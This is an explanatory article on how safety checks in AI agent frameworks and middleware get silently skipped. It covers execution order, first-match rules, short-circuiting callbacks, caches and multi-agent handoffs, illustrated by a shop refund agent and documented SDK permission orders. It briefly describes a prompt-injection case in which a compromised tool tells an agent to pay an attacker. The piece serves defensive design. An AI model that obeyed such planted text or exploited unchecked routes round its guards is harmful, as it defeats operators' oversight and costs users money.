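# Safety checks skipped because of execution order or routing in agent frameworks and middleware

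## How checks are placed in a chain, and what it means to skip one

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and then carries out the actions the model asks for, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying a refund. Companies that run agents usually add checks, which are pieces of code that inspect a message, an output or a requested action and can block it, change it or send it to a person for approval. Agent frameworks, the libraries many developers build on, also call these checks guardrails, filters or rails. A check's effect is the step it is meant to guard, such as paying the refund, sending the email or changing a record.

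A check runs only if other code calls it. That call can depend on the request's route, which rule the framework consults first, or how far the run has already gone. A silent skip occurs when an action takes effect without its check having run, and no error, warning or log entry records the omission. Web software had this problem before agents did, because web servers also pass each request through a chain of checks.

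### One agent run, from message to reply

Take a shop whose support agent can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.

1. The message reaches the shop's server, and the agent framework adds it to a prompt along with the shop's instructions. A check here can inspect the customer's words before the model receives them.
2. The framework calls the model. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function (say, `issue_refund`) and its arguments (the order number and the amount). The model runs nothing itself, so a check on its response still comes in time.
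3. The dispatcher, the part of the framework that matches the requested name to real code, prepares to run the function. A check just before this point has the tool's name, the arguments and usually the history of the session.
4. The tool runs and contacts the payment company. The operating system, or a sandbox that limits what the running code can touch, can still refuse a particular operation.
5. The framework adds the tool's result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model may ask for another tool, and the loop may turn dozens of times.
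6. The model writes a reply, which a last check can inspect before the customer gets it.

Real systems use several of these positions at once. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes one guard in the path of the model's response, another just before dispatch, and a sandbox during execution. The guards examine the whole proposed call, such as writing a file or contacting a service, while the sandbox reacts only when the running tool tries to reach a resource. Different information is available at each position. When a tool opens a network connection, the operating system has an address and a process number, but nothing that shows a refund is under way.

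Checks also differ in the verdicts they return. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), each guardrail receives the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments, and returns pass, block or corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which a proxy called ARM sits between the model and its tools and runs each call through an ordered series of layers. A denial at any layer ends the evaluation, while a pass only moves the call to the next layer.

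A web request travels in much the same way. When a customer's browser asks a shop to change a delivery address, the request first passes through middleware, a chain of pieces of code that can each pass it on or stop it. One piece writes a log line, the next confirms the login, and another tests whether this customer may edit this order. The web server's router corresponds to the dispatcher, and the code that changes the record corresponds to the tool. Many agent frameworks also use the word middleware for code that wraps a model call or a tool call. Others offer hooks, which are named points, such as "before a tool call", where the framework calls code that others have registered, sometimes known as a callback. Either way, the person who writes the check does not control whether it runs, because an earlier piece of middleware has to pass the request on or the framework has to reach the named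 point.

Checks can also break while running. A check that depends on a remote service may time out, and the surrounding code then either lets the request through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). The controller in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026), for example, fails closed when it lacks the evidence to trace where a step came from. A fail-closed setting takes effect only when the check is called, so it gives no protection on a route that skips the check.

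### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Silently skipping a security check breaks a rule developed for shared mainframes more than fifty years ago, that the check must always run. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force asked how users with different security clearances could safely share one machine. The panel based its answer on the reference monitor, the idea that the system validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The hardware and software that implement this idea must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

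The reasoning behind "always invoked" is directly relevant to agent frameworks. Anderson argued that if a system suspends validation for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An exemption therefore increases the amount of code that must be correct. The report's example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write files, the program called the operating system, most of which ran in a state where the hardware suspended that limit. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the validating mechanism, it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too many to test completely.

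Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the requirement complete mediation, as it is still known: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It requires a reliable way to identify where each request came from. It also requires designers to be suspicious of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder thought all eight of their design principles served best as warnings, since a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look again.

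Researchers now apply the same rule to agents. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, stress that the check must accompany every attempt at access, not only the first. Their proposed framework inspects all messages into and out of the agent that deals with outside services. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), mediation means that the system intercepts and evaluates an operation before the kernel, the core of the operating system, executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect. A monitor that observes events and reacts afterwards does not mediate them. *AgentBouncer* also stores verdicts for the rest of a run and can extend an approval from one resource to everything below a parent resource. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to distrust this kind of saving. The trade may well be sensible, since every operation still passes through the interception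 point, but later operations covered by an earlier approval go ahead without a fresh judgment.

Designs often assume complete mediation. ARM meets the always-invoked requirement only if the deployment leaves no other path to the tools. The authorization controller mentioned above does not extend its guarantee to actions that bypass its boundary. *Agenra* (2026), which pairs a policy language with a formally verified core, assumes that all relevant sends, writes and delegations pass through a point in its model, and it requires the dispatch path to be protected as well as the monitor. All three state these limits openly, but whoever installs the system has to make the assumption true and may never have read the paper.

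### Coverage on a graph

The assumption has an exact form. Draw each step of a run as a point and each possible move from one step to the next as an arrow. Some points are entry points, where work arrives. A path is any sequence of arrows from an entry point to an effect. Then:

*A check c covers an effect x if every path from every entry point to x passes through c.*

Compiler writers describe this relation by saying that c dominates x. Equivalently, erasing c from the drawing leaves no route to x.

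Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Complete Mediation*, used a definition of this kind for the Linux kernel. For each variable that refers to a protected object, they aimed to verify that every path from the function that initializes the variable to the functions that operate on it contains a security check. Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012), in *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, used dominance to remove redundant checks rather than to find missing ones. Their tool places authorization hooks, program statements that check whether a given user may perform a given operation on a given object, and removes a hook when existing hooks that dominate the operation make it redundant.

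Suppose the shop's refund requests arrive by four routes: the website's chat window, the phone app, an email inbox, and a nightly job that retries refunds that failed earlier in the day. The first three call a function that runs the refund check and then the dispatcher, but the nightly job calls the dispatcher directly. If the shop handles 10,000 refund calls a day and 2% come from the nightly job, 200 calls a day reach the payment company unchecked.

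How good is the coverage? Measured by traffic it is 98%, and measured by entry points it is three out of four. By the definition it is absent, because one path to the effect avoids the check. The strict answer is the useful one for security, since traffic shares describe only how people happen to use the system today. The nightly job might carry 30% of refunds next month, after an outage at the payment company. (A check on the far side of the dispatcher would cover all four routes, though where best to put checks is a larger design question.)

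The definition needs care because an agent runs in a loop. A check that runs once, on the customer's opening message, dominates every later tool call because every path to a tool passes through it. Yet the model may then request twenty tools, with arguments that did not exist when the check ran. To check every refund, the graph needs a separate point for each turn of the loop, or the definition must also require the check to run again between one refund and the next. Either change expresses the "not just the first" condition in graph form.

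Several checks can also cover an effect jointly. If the website and the app each have their own copy of the refund check, neither copy dominates the refund, but every path from those two routes passes through one of them. However, the copies can become inconsistent over time.

A graph's accuracy depends on the inventory it is built from. In an experiment with a gateway, queued workers and databases running as real processes, *Matoi* (2026) records separately whether a guard was selected, whether it qualified and whether it enforced anything, because a guard listed in a graph can fail to activate or can miss a physical route. When the experimenters supplied an incomplete inventory of paths as if it were complete, the result was a false report of coverage in all 45 test cases, and the graph alone contained nothing that could have revealed the mistake.

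*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can reach its effect, many of which involve no ordinary tool call. For example, a tool may start a background process that outlives the call, submit a job to a scheduler or contact a helper program on the same machine. The paper also identifies which paths a check can inspect from each of several positions. A gateway in front of tools that communicate over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol, fully covers one of the 15. Permission checks inside the agent program cover five, and a monitor in the operating system's kernel could cover 13. Five paths can't be inspected from any position above the kernel, so combining those positions still leaves them unchecked. The test runs in *guardscope* exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the other results come from analysis of the designs. The runs also showed that a product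 can check much less than its position allows, because the kernel-level control they tested had no hook covering the seven tool-call actions and left them all unchecked.

*Kairos* (2026) explains why a monitor's position matters. A monitor at the dispatch layer receives only the actions an agent declares, and a tool with a harmless name may do much more than its name suggests. *Kairos* puts its monitor on the host's input and output, with an isolation layer that exposes no other channel, so coverage does not depend on the interface the agent uses.

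### Why the skip is silent

A check writes its log entry when it runs, so a skipped check records no refusal, approval or error. Toyoda and colleagues class an action as checked if its channel crosses an enforcement point, as prevented if a mechanism outside the policy (such as a network filter) blocks it, and as bypassed if neither happens. A bypassed action takes effect and produces no decision record. They ran a design that put permission checks inside the agent and a gateway in front of its tools. The controls checked every tool call, but 8 of the 15 test actions took effect each time without any policy evaluation, and the controls' own logs for those runs would look complete without them.

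In the refund example, a dashboard would show little sign of the skipped check. Suppose that one refund request in a hundred should be refused and that the check catches every such request it receives. Full coverage would produce about 100 refusals a day. Without the nightly job's requests, the check handles 9,800 calls and refuses about 98. Chance alone moves a daily count of that size by about ten in either direction, so nobody will notice a shortfall of two. If the nightly job has always bypassed the check, the count never dropped at all. Most dashboards would compute the refusal rate from the calls the check handled, so it would stay at 1%. Response times and error counts would not change either. Meanwhile, about two bad refunds go out each day, or some 700 a year. To find the gap, someone would have to count the payments independently of the check and compare the 9,902 or so refunds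 that the payment company pays out each day with the 9,702 or so that the check approved.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors that open an unwanted access path go unnoticed because normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access. They also wrote that a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people soon complain about, whereas one that lists what to exclude tends to fail by allowing access, which draws no complaints. They therefore recommended fail-safe defaults, a principle they credited to E. Glaser, under which access is denied unless a rule grants it. The failure in the shop's nightly job is also easy to miss, because the refunds arrive, the customers are content, and the code appears to work.

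Better record-keeping inside the same system does not solve this. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) states that an authority's ledger cannot reveal an effect that bypassed every record the authority owns. An independent and complete journal kept at the target, here the payment company's own list of refunds, can reveal the omission, but only after the money has gone.

### Failures that resemble a skip

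Several other failures also let through a harmful effect that a check should have stopped. They need different repairs, so it helps to find out for any incident whether the check ran at all.

Often the check ran but gave the wrong result. A classifier may score a fraudulent request as harmless, or a rule may set the refund limit at £5,000 where someone meant £500. The log then holds an approval that an investigator can read and dispute, and the remedy is a better classifier or a corrected rule. Coverage figures don't reveal these errors, because *guardscope*'s label "checked" means only that the action crossed an enforcement point, whether or not the decision was right. A more accurate classifier, in turn, doesn't fix the skipped checks on the 200 nightly refunds.

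Two programs can also interpret the same input differently. A web filter may decode a request one way and the application behind it another, so the filter approves one request and the application carries out a different one. The check ran on every path, and its result may have been correct for the request as the filter decoded it. The fix is to make both programs decode requests the same way.

Data can change between the check and the use. For example, the refund check approves a payment to the account on file, and someone edits the account before the money leaves. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger guarded against this in the kernel by requiring that no variable be reassigned between its security check and the operation; if one is, the verification starts again from the new assignment. For services that agents call, *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) finds that mediating every exposed call is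 not enough when the provider's state changes after the check, or when work that the check admitted continues after the call returns. In the paper's audit of 20 operations, the versions offered to agents as tools omitted, weakened or moved the relevant control in nine. Unlike an omitted control, a moved one may still run on every path, but too early or too late to protect the effect.

Prompt injection, the failure most often associated with agents, occurs when the model reads its input. An attacker hides an instruction in a document or a tool's result, and the model follows it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a note telling the agent to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker. Whether a payment check then runs depends on the framework's control flow. If the check covers that path, it runs on the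 fraudulent payment as it would on an honest one, though it may not catch the fraud. Otherwise the payment goes out unchecked, as would a wrong payment the model requested by mistake. The two problems compound each other. *Agenra*'s threat model assumes that planted text can influence which operations the agent requests and in what order, which gives an attacker some control over the path a run takes.

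A check that fails open is a borderline case of a skipped check. Execution reached the check and started it, but the check returned no verdict and the effect went ahead. If the timeout produces a warning, operators can find and count such cases. If the surrounding code suppresses the error, the outcome is indistinguishable from a skip, and it seems reasonable to treat it as one.

### Why the order is often unclear

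To know whether a check runs first, a developer has to find out the execution order, which can be uncertain for different reasons.

Readers may misunderstand the order even when the documentation states it. Suppose a manual explains that the middleware registered last runs first, because each new piece wraps the ones before it. A developer reading the configuration from top to bottom will naturally assume the opposite. The software is working as documented, so its makers have no flaw to fix. Names also mislead. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that the names and documentation of agent frameworks' controls lead operators to assume stronger guarantees than the controls deliver, and that the documentation often doesn't mention the difference.

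Behaviour can also change between versions. In the X server, the program that manages windows on many Unix systems, the set of operations with authorization hooks changed, though not the order of the hooks. According to Muthukumaran and colleagues, developers proposed the original hook placement in 2003 and deployed it in 2007. Version 1.4 still had no hooks for certain classes of object, including "selection" objects, and version 1.5 added them. Even a careful policy could not have protected those objects in version 1.4. A claim about coverage therefore needs a version number, because an upgrade that rearranges a chain can make the claim false.

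In other cases, nobody ever specified where the checks should go. Muthukumaran and colleagues reported that developers had no agreed definition of a security-sensitive operation, so they decided where to place hooks through informal discussion on mailing lists. The X server's code contained 9,133 accesses to fields of the data types that researchers would traditionally have treated as sensitive, and clearly far fewer hooks. The PostgreSQL community was still debating which database objects needed protection. The order of checks in a chain can also be unspecified. It may depend on the sequence in which files happen to load, and it may hold for years without anyone having promised it. When it changes, the maintainers can fairly reply that they broke no promise, and the developer whose check no longer runs first may find no warning in the release notes.

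## Rules that decide early, so that later checks never run

Even when a framework documents the order of its checks, an earlier step can decide a request before a later check runs. Many rule lists use first-match evaluation, in which the software compares a request with each rule in turn, applies the first one that matches and ignores the rest. Chains of code can similarly short-circuit, meaning that one step returns an answer and the later steps don't run. Both behaviours are normal and intended, but they cause trouble when an early rule or step approves a request that a later check would have refused.

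In the extreme case, an earlier rule matches every request that a later rule would match. The later rule, called a shadowed rule, can then never take effect. It still appears in the configuration file, so an auditor will probably count it as protection.

### Conflicts between firewall rules

Network engineers studied this problem in firewalls long before anyone built agents. A firewall checks each packet against an ordered list of rules, using fields such as the source and destination addresses, and accepts or denies it. *Misconfiguration Management* (2019) reports that when several rules match a packet, most firewalls apply the first match, and that this strategy itself introduces redundant rules and shadowing, where an earlier rule keeps a later one from ever applying.

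Ehab Al-Shaer and Hazem Hamed analysed such conflicts in *Modeling and management of firewall policies* (2004). The full definitions appear in a follow-up by Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*. Within one firewall, two overlapping rules can conflict in four ways:

- **Shadowing:** the earlier rule matches every packet that the later rule matches, and has the opposite action. The later rule never takes effect, which the paper treats as a critical error.
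- **Correlation:** the rules have opposite actions, and each matches some of the other's packets but not all. Their order determines what happens to the packets they share. This is only a warning, because either order might be the intended one.
- **Generalization:** the later rule matches everything the earlier one does and more, with the opposite action. This too is only a warning, since administrators often write exceptions this way.
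- **Redundancy:** two rules take the same action on the same packets, so removing one changes nothing. The paper counts this as an error because it slows down filtering.

Three rules are enough to show all four. Suppose the shop's firewall has this list:

| Order | Action | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept | any computer in the office | any server |
| 2 | deny | the reception laptop | the payment server |
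| 3 | deny | anywhere | the payment server |

The laptop is in the office, so rule 1 shadows rule 2 and the laptop can reach the payment server. Rule 2 is also redundant, because rule 3 denies the same traffic. Rules 1 and 3 are correlated, since both match traffic from the office to the payment server. Rule 1 applies only because it comes first.

Swapping the first two rules, without changing either one, makes the firewall block the laptop. The office rule becomes a generalization of the laptop rule, a broad permission with an exception before it. The redundancy is also gone, because if someone deleted the laptop rule, the office rule would accept the laptop's traffic before rule 3 could deny it. The correlation remains, and only the administrator can say whether the rest of the office should reach the payment server.

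Al-Shaer and colleagues also tested how often people make such mistakes by asking 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy, once for a single firewall and once for a network with three. For the single firewall, where the lists averaged 40 rules, anomalies amounted to about 8% of the rules written by experts and 27% of those written by beginners. With three firewalls, the figures rose to 18% and 39%. The sample was small, with 12 people across three levels of experience, and the totals include redundant rules and warnings, many of them harmless. But the administrators wrote these lists from scratch for an exercise, while a large company's firewall may hold hundreds of rules that different people added at different times.

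Agent permission rules match patterns in tool names and arguments, much as firewall rules match patterns in addresses, so the same conflicts arise. The analogy doesn't hold for checks written as code, because a program can prove that one address range contains another but can't in general work out which calls an arbitrary function would refuse.

### Six steps in the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building agents on top of Claude Code, its coding agent. It combines declarative rules with developers' own code. As Anthropic documented the order in November 2026, a tool call goes through up to six steps:

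1. **Hooks.** These run first and can deny the call or pass it on. A hook can also return "allow", but the call must still face the deny and ask rules.
2. **Deny rules.** If one matches, Claude Code denies the call, whatever the permission mode and whatever a hook returned.
3. **Ask rules.** If one matches, the call goes straight to the `canUseTool` callback for confirmation, even in the mode that otherwise bypasses prompts.
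4. **Permission mode.** This is a setting for the session. The `bypassPermissions` mode approves nearly everything that gets this far, `acceptEdits` approves file edits and some file commands within the working directory, and the default mode passes the call on.
5. **Allow rules.** If one matches, Claude Code approves the call, with a few exceptions such as deleting critical directories. Some low-risk calls, such as reading a file in the working directory, need no rule and also get their approval here.
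6. **The `canUseTool` callback.** The developer's own function, which may put the question to a person, decides any call still unresolved.

`canUseTool` receives only the tool calls that earlier steps leave undecided, although its name suggests that it rules on every call. Suppose the shop's developer writes this callback to refuse any refund above £200. The `allowed_tools` setting approves the listed tools in advance and leaves unlisted tools available, but the developer later adds the refund tool to it, thinking that it defines which tools the agent may use. Step 5 now approves every refund, so a refund of £2,000 goes out without the £200 check running.

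Anthropic warns that permission checks in the callback are "silently bypassed" for any tool that an earlier step approves. The warning is fairly new and was not in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* page in May 2026. The recommended fix is to move the check into a `PreToolUse` hook, which runs at step 1. In the documented order, the hook receives every tool call that goes through these steps, including those that an allow rule or a permissive mode would approve before the callback runs. Its refusal holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode.

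Anthropic's SDK shares this gap with Snowflake's agent SDK, which has a callback of the same name. According to Snowflake's guide, *Handle approvals and user input*, a tool that matches an allow or deny rule never reaches the callback.

A developer also cannot apply the same fix in another product just by looking for a hook with a similar name. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers the company's own agent software, lists a nine-step order in which ordinary `pre_tool_use` hooks come eighth. They run only on calls that no rule has settled and that the session's safety mode would send to a person for approval. A refund limit placed there would miss every refund that an allow rule had approved. For an early, mandatory check, Docker has a different hook, `tool_guard`, which runs before the rules.

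### What the start-up warning misses

When a program starts a query, the TypeScript version of Anthropic's SDK checks whether the developer has supplied a `canUseTool` callback along with settings that would approve calls before they reach it. If so, the SDK emits a warning with the code `CLAUDE_SDK_CAN_USE_TOOL_SHADOWED`. Either `bypassPermissions` mode or an `allowedTools` entry that is just a tool name, such as `Read`, triggers the warning. The warning blocks nothing and changes no settings. It may also be a false alarm, since the developer may never have wanted the callback to check those calls.

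Several other configurations also skip the callback, but without triggering the warning. `acceptEdits` mode approves file edits before the callback runs. An allow entry restricted to certain arguments, such as `Bash(ls *)`, does the same for matching calls. Allow rules from settings files also skip the callback without a warning, which is probably the most serious omission, because the person who wrote the callback may not have written those files.

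A rule can reach a settings file without anyone typing it. Anthropic explains that when a user of Claude Code answers a prompt about a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves an allow rule in a local file that applies to later sessions in the same repository. An SDK application that loads the file would apply that rule too. The warning may also miss a later change, because the SDK emits it only once, when it constructs the query, and a program can change the permission mode during a session. A start-up without the warning is therefore weak evidence that the callback will run.

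Some rules have no effect because they match nothing. Al-Shaer and colleagues used a fifth category, irrelevance, for firewall rules that no traffic on that part of the network could match. Similarly, Anthropic notes that a path rule written for `Write` in the SDK matches no call, because path rules for every built-in tool that writes files must use the name `Edit`. A developer whose only rule denies `Write` on a folder of customer records has not protected that folder.

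### The same refund under two documented orders

Anthropic has changed the documented order of these steps. In November 2025, its *SDK Permissions* put allow rules before ask rules. By March 2026, it put allow rules after the permission mode and left ask rules out of the numbered list.

| Documentation as of | Order of steps |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | hooks, deny rules, allow rules, ask rules, mode, callback |
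| March 2026 | hooks, deny rules, mode, allow rules, callback |
| May 2026 | the same five, with a note that a hook's "allow" does not skip deny or ask rules |
| November 2026 | hooks, deny rules, ask rules, mode, allow rules, callback |

Suppose the shop has two rules. One allows every tool that the support agent uses, and the other requires confirmation before a refund. The agent requests a £400 refund in default mode. No hook blocks the call, and no deny rule matches it.

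Under the November 2025 order, the framework checks allow rules first. The broad allow rule matches every call that the ask rule was written for, so the ask rule never takes effect and the refund tool runs without a prompt. Under the November 2026 order, the framework checks ask rules first, so the ask rule works as an exception to the allow rule. The refund goes to the callback, where a person can refuse it, while an order lookup matches no ask rule and runs under the allow rule without a prompt.

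If one rule instead requires confirmation for every tool and another allows order lookups, the old evaluation order let lookups run freely, while in the present one the ask rule shadows the allow rule and a person must confirm each lookup. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that a more specific rule gets no priority, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad ask or deny rule. The new evaluation order still shadows rules, but the rules it disables are ones that save effort, and users will notice the extra prompts, whereas the old one could disable a protective rule without anyone noticing.

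This comparison is based on documentation, not on tests of the software. Anthropic may have changed the code or only corrected an inaccurate description of it. Either way, the page from March 2026 suggests that the change came within about four months. That page's list places allow rules after the mode and omits ask rules, but a note further down places ask rules before the mode.

Anyone relying on such a page has to keep rereading it. Soldani (2026) checked his *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against Anthropic's documentation in August and again on 12 November. In under three months, Anthropic added 41 pages to the index and removed 29, leaving 203.

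Docker deliberately evaluates deny rules first, then allow, then ask, and tells users that an ask entry does not override a matching allow rule. Someone who moved the shop's two rules from Anthropic's software to Docker's would lose the confirmation step for refunds, even if they translated each rule faithfully.

That confirmation may protect less than the rule's author hopes. In the user study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Putting ask rules first guarantees a prompt, but a tired shop assistant may still click "yes". For refunds that should never happen, a deny rule or a hook offers firmer protection.

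### A cache ahead of a policy check

In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), another framework for building agents, a developer can register a list of callback functions for each named point in a run. According to Google's *Types of Callbacks*, ADK's Python version calls these functions in the listed order, uses the first result returned as the outcome, and skips the remaining functions.

Google's sample list is `[check_policy, log_request]`. If `check_policy` blocks a request by returning its own reply, `log_request` never runs, so the log contains only requests that passed and can't be used to count refusals. If the order were reversed, the log would also include blocked requests, as long as `log_request` returns nothing.

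Ordinary callbacks, which run before or after an agent, a model call or a tool call, end the callback chain only if they return a value that Python treats as true. Python treats `None` (no value) and an empty dictionary as false, so neither ends the chain. Error callbacks end the chain if they return anything other than `None`, even an empty dictionary.

ADK handles an empty dictionary differently in these two kinds of callback, which can cause mistakes in both. If a check before a tool call returns one to mean "blocked", ADK treats it as no answer, continues to the next callback and runs the tool if no later callback blocks the call. If a callback for tool errors returns one to mean "nothing to add", ADK suppresses the error, uses the empty dictionary as the tool's result and skips any remaining error callbacks, including one that would have alerted someone to a failed payment.

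ADK also has plugins, which a developer registers once for all the agents in an application. Google's *Plugins* recommends them over callbacks for security checks. Plugins run before an agent's own callbacks, and when one returns a value, ADK skips the later plugins, the planned action and the agent's own callbacks for that step. Google lists policy enforcement and response caching among the typical uses, but a caching plugin that returns a stored response can cause ADK to skip a policy plugin that comes after it.

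Suppose the shop's staff and customers use the same agent. The developer registers a cache plugin first, to save time, and then a policy plugin that checks whether the person asking may see a given order.

1. A staff member asks about order 4417. The cache holds nothing and returns no value, so the policy plugin runs and approves. The tool fetches the buyer's name and address, and the cache stores them under the order number.
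2. A customer who means to ask about order 4471 types 4417 by mistake. The cache returns the stored record, which ends the chain. The policy plugin doesn't run, and the customer receives a stranger's address.

The cache itself isn't faulty, and it would be harmless in an application where every user may see all the data. A cache hit skips the tool as well as the check, so it can't send out an unchecked refund. The remaining risk is that it releases stored data without the check.

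Registering the policy plugin first solves the problem. It adds one policy check per call, and the cache still saves the slower lookup. The developer could instead store results separately for each user, which would stop this leak, but a staff member who had since lost access to customer records could still retrieve the stored copies. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered approvals for this reason. If the policy check is one of the agent's own callbacks, reordering the plugins doesn't help, because every plugin runs before it.

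TanStack AI, a toolkit for adding AI chat to web applications, follows a similar pattern. According to TanStack's *Middleware*, middleware runs in the order the developer lists it, and the hook that runs before a tool call stops at the first middleware that returns a decision. The toolkit includes middleware for caching tool results, so a developer who also uses a guard should list the guard first. Otherwise, a cached result could stop the hook before the guard runs. The hook can also change a tool's input. If this counts as a decision, which is worth checking, the tool would still run, but without the guards listed after that middleware.

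### When stopping early is justified

The most obvious good reason to use a short circuit is speed. A cached answer avoids the delay and expense of a model call. The time saved by skipping a check depends on the check. Suppose a tool call takes two seconds and the shop has four simple rule checks of 5 milliseconds each. Skipping all four saves about 1% of the total time, which is a poor reason to leave a gap. If the shop also asks a second language model to review each call, and the review takes one second, skipping the review saves about a third of the total time. Sending only doubtful calls to the reviewer then makes sense, provided that someone has decided which approvals may bypass it.

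Speed better justifies ending the chain of checks after a refusal than after an approval. Once one check has refused a call, later checks could only refuse it again, so skipping them loses no protection, though it may lose a log entry, as in Google's sample list. After an approval, a later check might still find a problem. A designer can keep much of the time saved by letting only refusals end the chain, which is close to the "deny wins" approach.

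The other argument for a fixed order is that it makes the outcome predictable, because one rule decides each call and an investigator can name it. *Metis* (2026), a system that controls the tool calls of software agents, has a plan mode in which an agent may prepare changes but not make them. Plan mode takes precedence over ordinary rules, so an allow rule left over from earlier work can't authorize a change. However, Metis applies ordinary rules before it tests whether a file lies outside the permitted folders. An allow rule could therefore settle a call before that test runs, unless the rule step has its own safeguard, which the design permits.

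*MetaPermit* (2026) also uses an ordered list of rules in which earlier ones take precedence. In one example, taken from the AgentDojo set of test tasks for agents under attack, a user asks a banking agent to return an excess dinner payment to a friend, but an attacker has planted text to make the agent send a payment to a different account. Rule 4 denies payments whose details don't match the user's request. It doesn't apply to the genuine refund, so evaluation continues to rule 8, which allows the refund.

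First-match evaluation works as intended here, but what each printed rule means depends on the rules above it. To keep the list readable, *MetaPermit* omits from later rules any condition that an earlier rule has already dealt with. Rule 8, for example, does not repeat the requirement that rule 4 enforces. If a maintainer copied rule 8 as printed into another policy, or moved it above rule 4, it could allow payments that the original list denied.

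Predictability also requires that the software follow the stated order. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a program around a model whose designers wanted prohibitions to come before the permission mode, hooks, automatic checkers and requests for approval, but reports that the program does not yet follow this order. The program did pass a test of a related guarantee, that no later layer can turn a refusal or an ask rule into an approval. The failures to test for include a hook's approval that overrides a deny rule and an old "always allow" that overrides a newer denial.

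Stricter precedence is also less convenient for users. In the same design, allow rules in a shared project file have no effect until the user trusts the folder. Until then, anyone who had relied on those rules must approve each command separately or write their own rules.

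## Checks in agent frameworks that cover only some routes

Putting checks in a sensible order helps only the requests that enter the chain of checks. Developers attach each check to a part of the program, such as an agent, a web address or a dispatcher. If someone later adds a route to the same tool that bypasses that part, the check still runs on the old route but not on the new one. Some of these gaps are deliberate and documented. Others were found only after release, and the vendors then fixed them.

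### A refund request that passes through three agents

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library for building systems in which several agents share the work. One agent can hand a conversation over to another, which then deals with the customer directly. Developers can attach guardrails to agents or to tools, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives a different boundary for each kind:

- An input guardrail runs only if its agent is the one that starts the chain.
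- An output guardrail runs only if its agent writes the final answer.
- A tool guardrail checks only the function tools to which the developer has attached it. A function tool is a piece of the developer's own code that the model can ask to run.

Suppose the shop splits its support work among three agents. A triage agent greets customers, an orders agent looks up purchases, and a refunds agent can pay money back. The developer gives every agent one input guardrail and one output guardrail, and gives the refund tool a guardrail that rejects any amount above £200. By default, input guardrails run alongside the model, which creates a timing problem, so she makes them finish before the model starts. A customer then asks for a refund on a broken kettle.

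| Step | Guardrails that run | Guardrails that don't run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The triage agent receives the message | triage input | |
| 2. The triage agent hands over to the orders agent | none | triage output, orders input |
| 3. The orders agent looks up the purchase | none (the lookup tool has no guardrail) | |
| 4. The orders agent hands over to the refunds agent | none | orders output, refunds input |
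| 5. The refunds agent calls the refund tool | the £200 limit | |
| 6. The refunds agent writes the reply | refunds output | |

Only two of the six agent-level guardrails run. In any chain of *n* different agents with one guardrail of each kind per agent, two of the 2*n* guardrails run, or 1/*n* of the total.

The guardrails that run also vary between conversations. If the triage agent answers a question about opening hours itself, its output guardrail checks the reply, but if it hands the customer over to another agent, that agent's output guardrail checks the reply instead, and its rules may be quite different.

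Ordinary testing can easily miss this. Suppose the refunds agent's input guardrail looks for signs of fraud, such as several recent claims from one customer. A developer would probably test it by starting the refunds agent alone and sending it a suspicious request. The guardrail would block the request and the test would pass, because the refunds agent comes first. The fraud check never runs in the shop's real conversations, where the refunds agent comes third, so only a test that begins with the triage agent would reveal the gap.

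According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation for the TypeScript version of the SDK, input guardrails are for the user's input, so they run only if their agent comes first. Developers configure guardrails on agents because different agents often need different ones. Both reasons are sensible, since checking the user's input once avoids repeating the work at every handoff, and a guardrail is easier to understand when its code is beside its agent's.

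The two reasons are hard to reconcile, though. If different agents need different guardrails, the triage agent's guardrail is unlikely to check for what the refunds agent's guardrail would have caught. The refunds agent may also receive material that didn't exist when the customer wrote in, such as the result of the order lookup or text that another agent added.

Other products apply guardrails at different points. In Opal, an agent platform from the software company Optimizely, a guardrail for a specialized agent evaluates each input the agent receives and blocks the message if any input violates a policy, according to Optimizely's *Assign an input guardrail to a specialized agent*. Under that rule, the shop's fraud check would presumably run at step 4. This adds an evaluation for every message to that agent, even those an earlier guardrail has already approved.

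### Attaching the check to the tool

For workflows in which a manager agent directs specialists, OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every custom tool call to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, rather than rely on agent-level guardrails alone. The shop's £200 limit follows this advice, so it runs whichever agent calls the refund tool, including the triage agent if a developer later gives it that tool.

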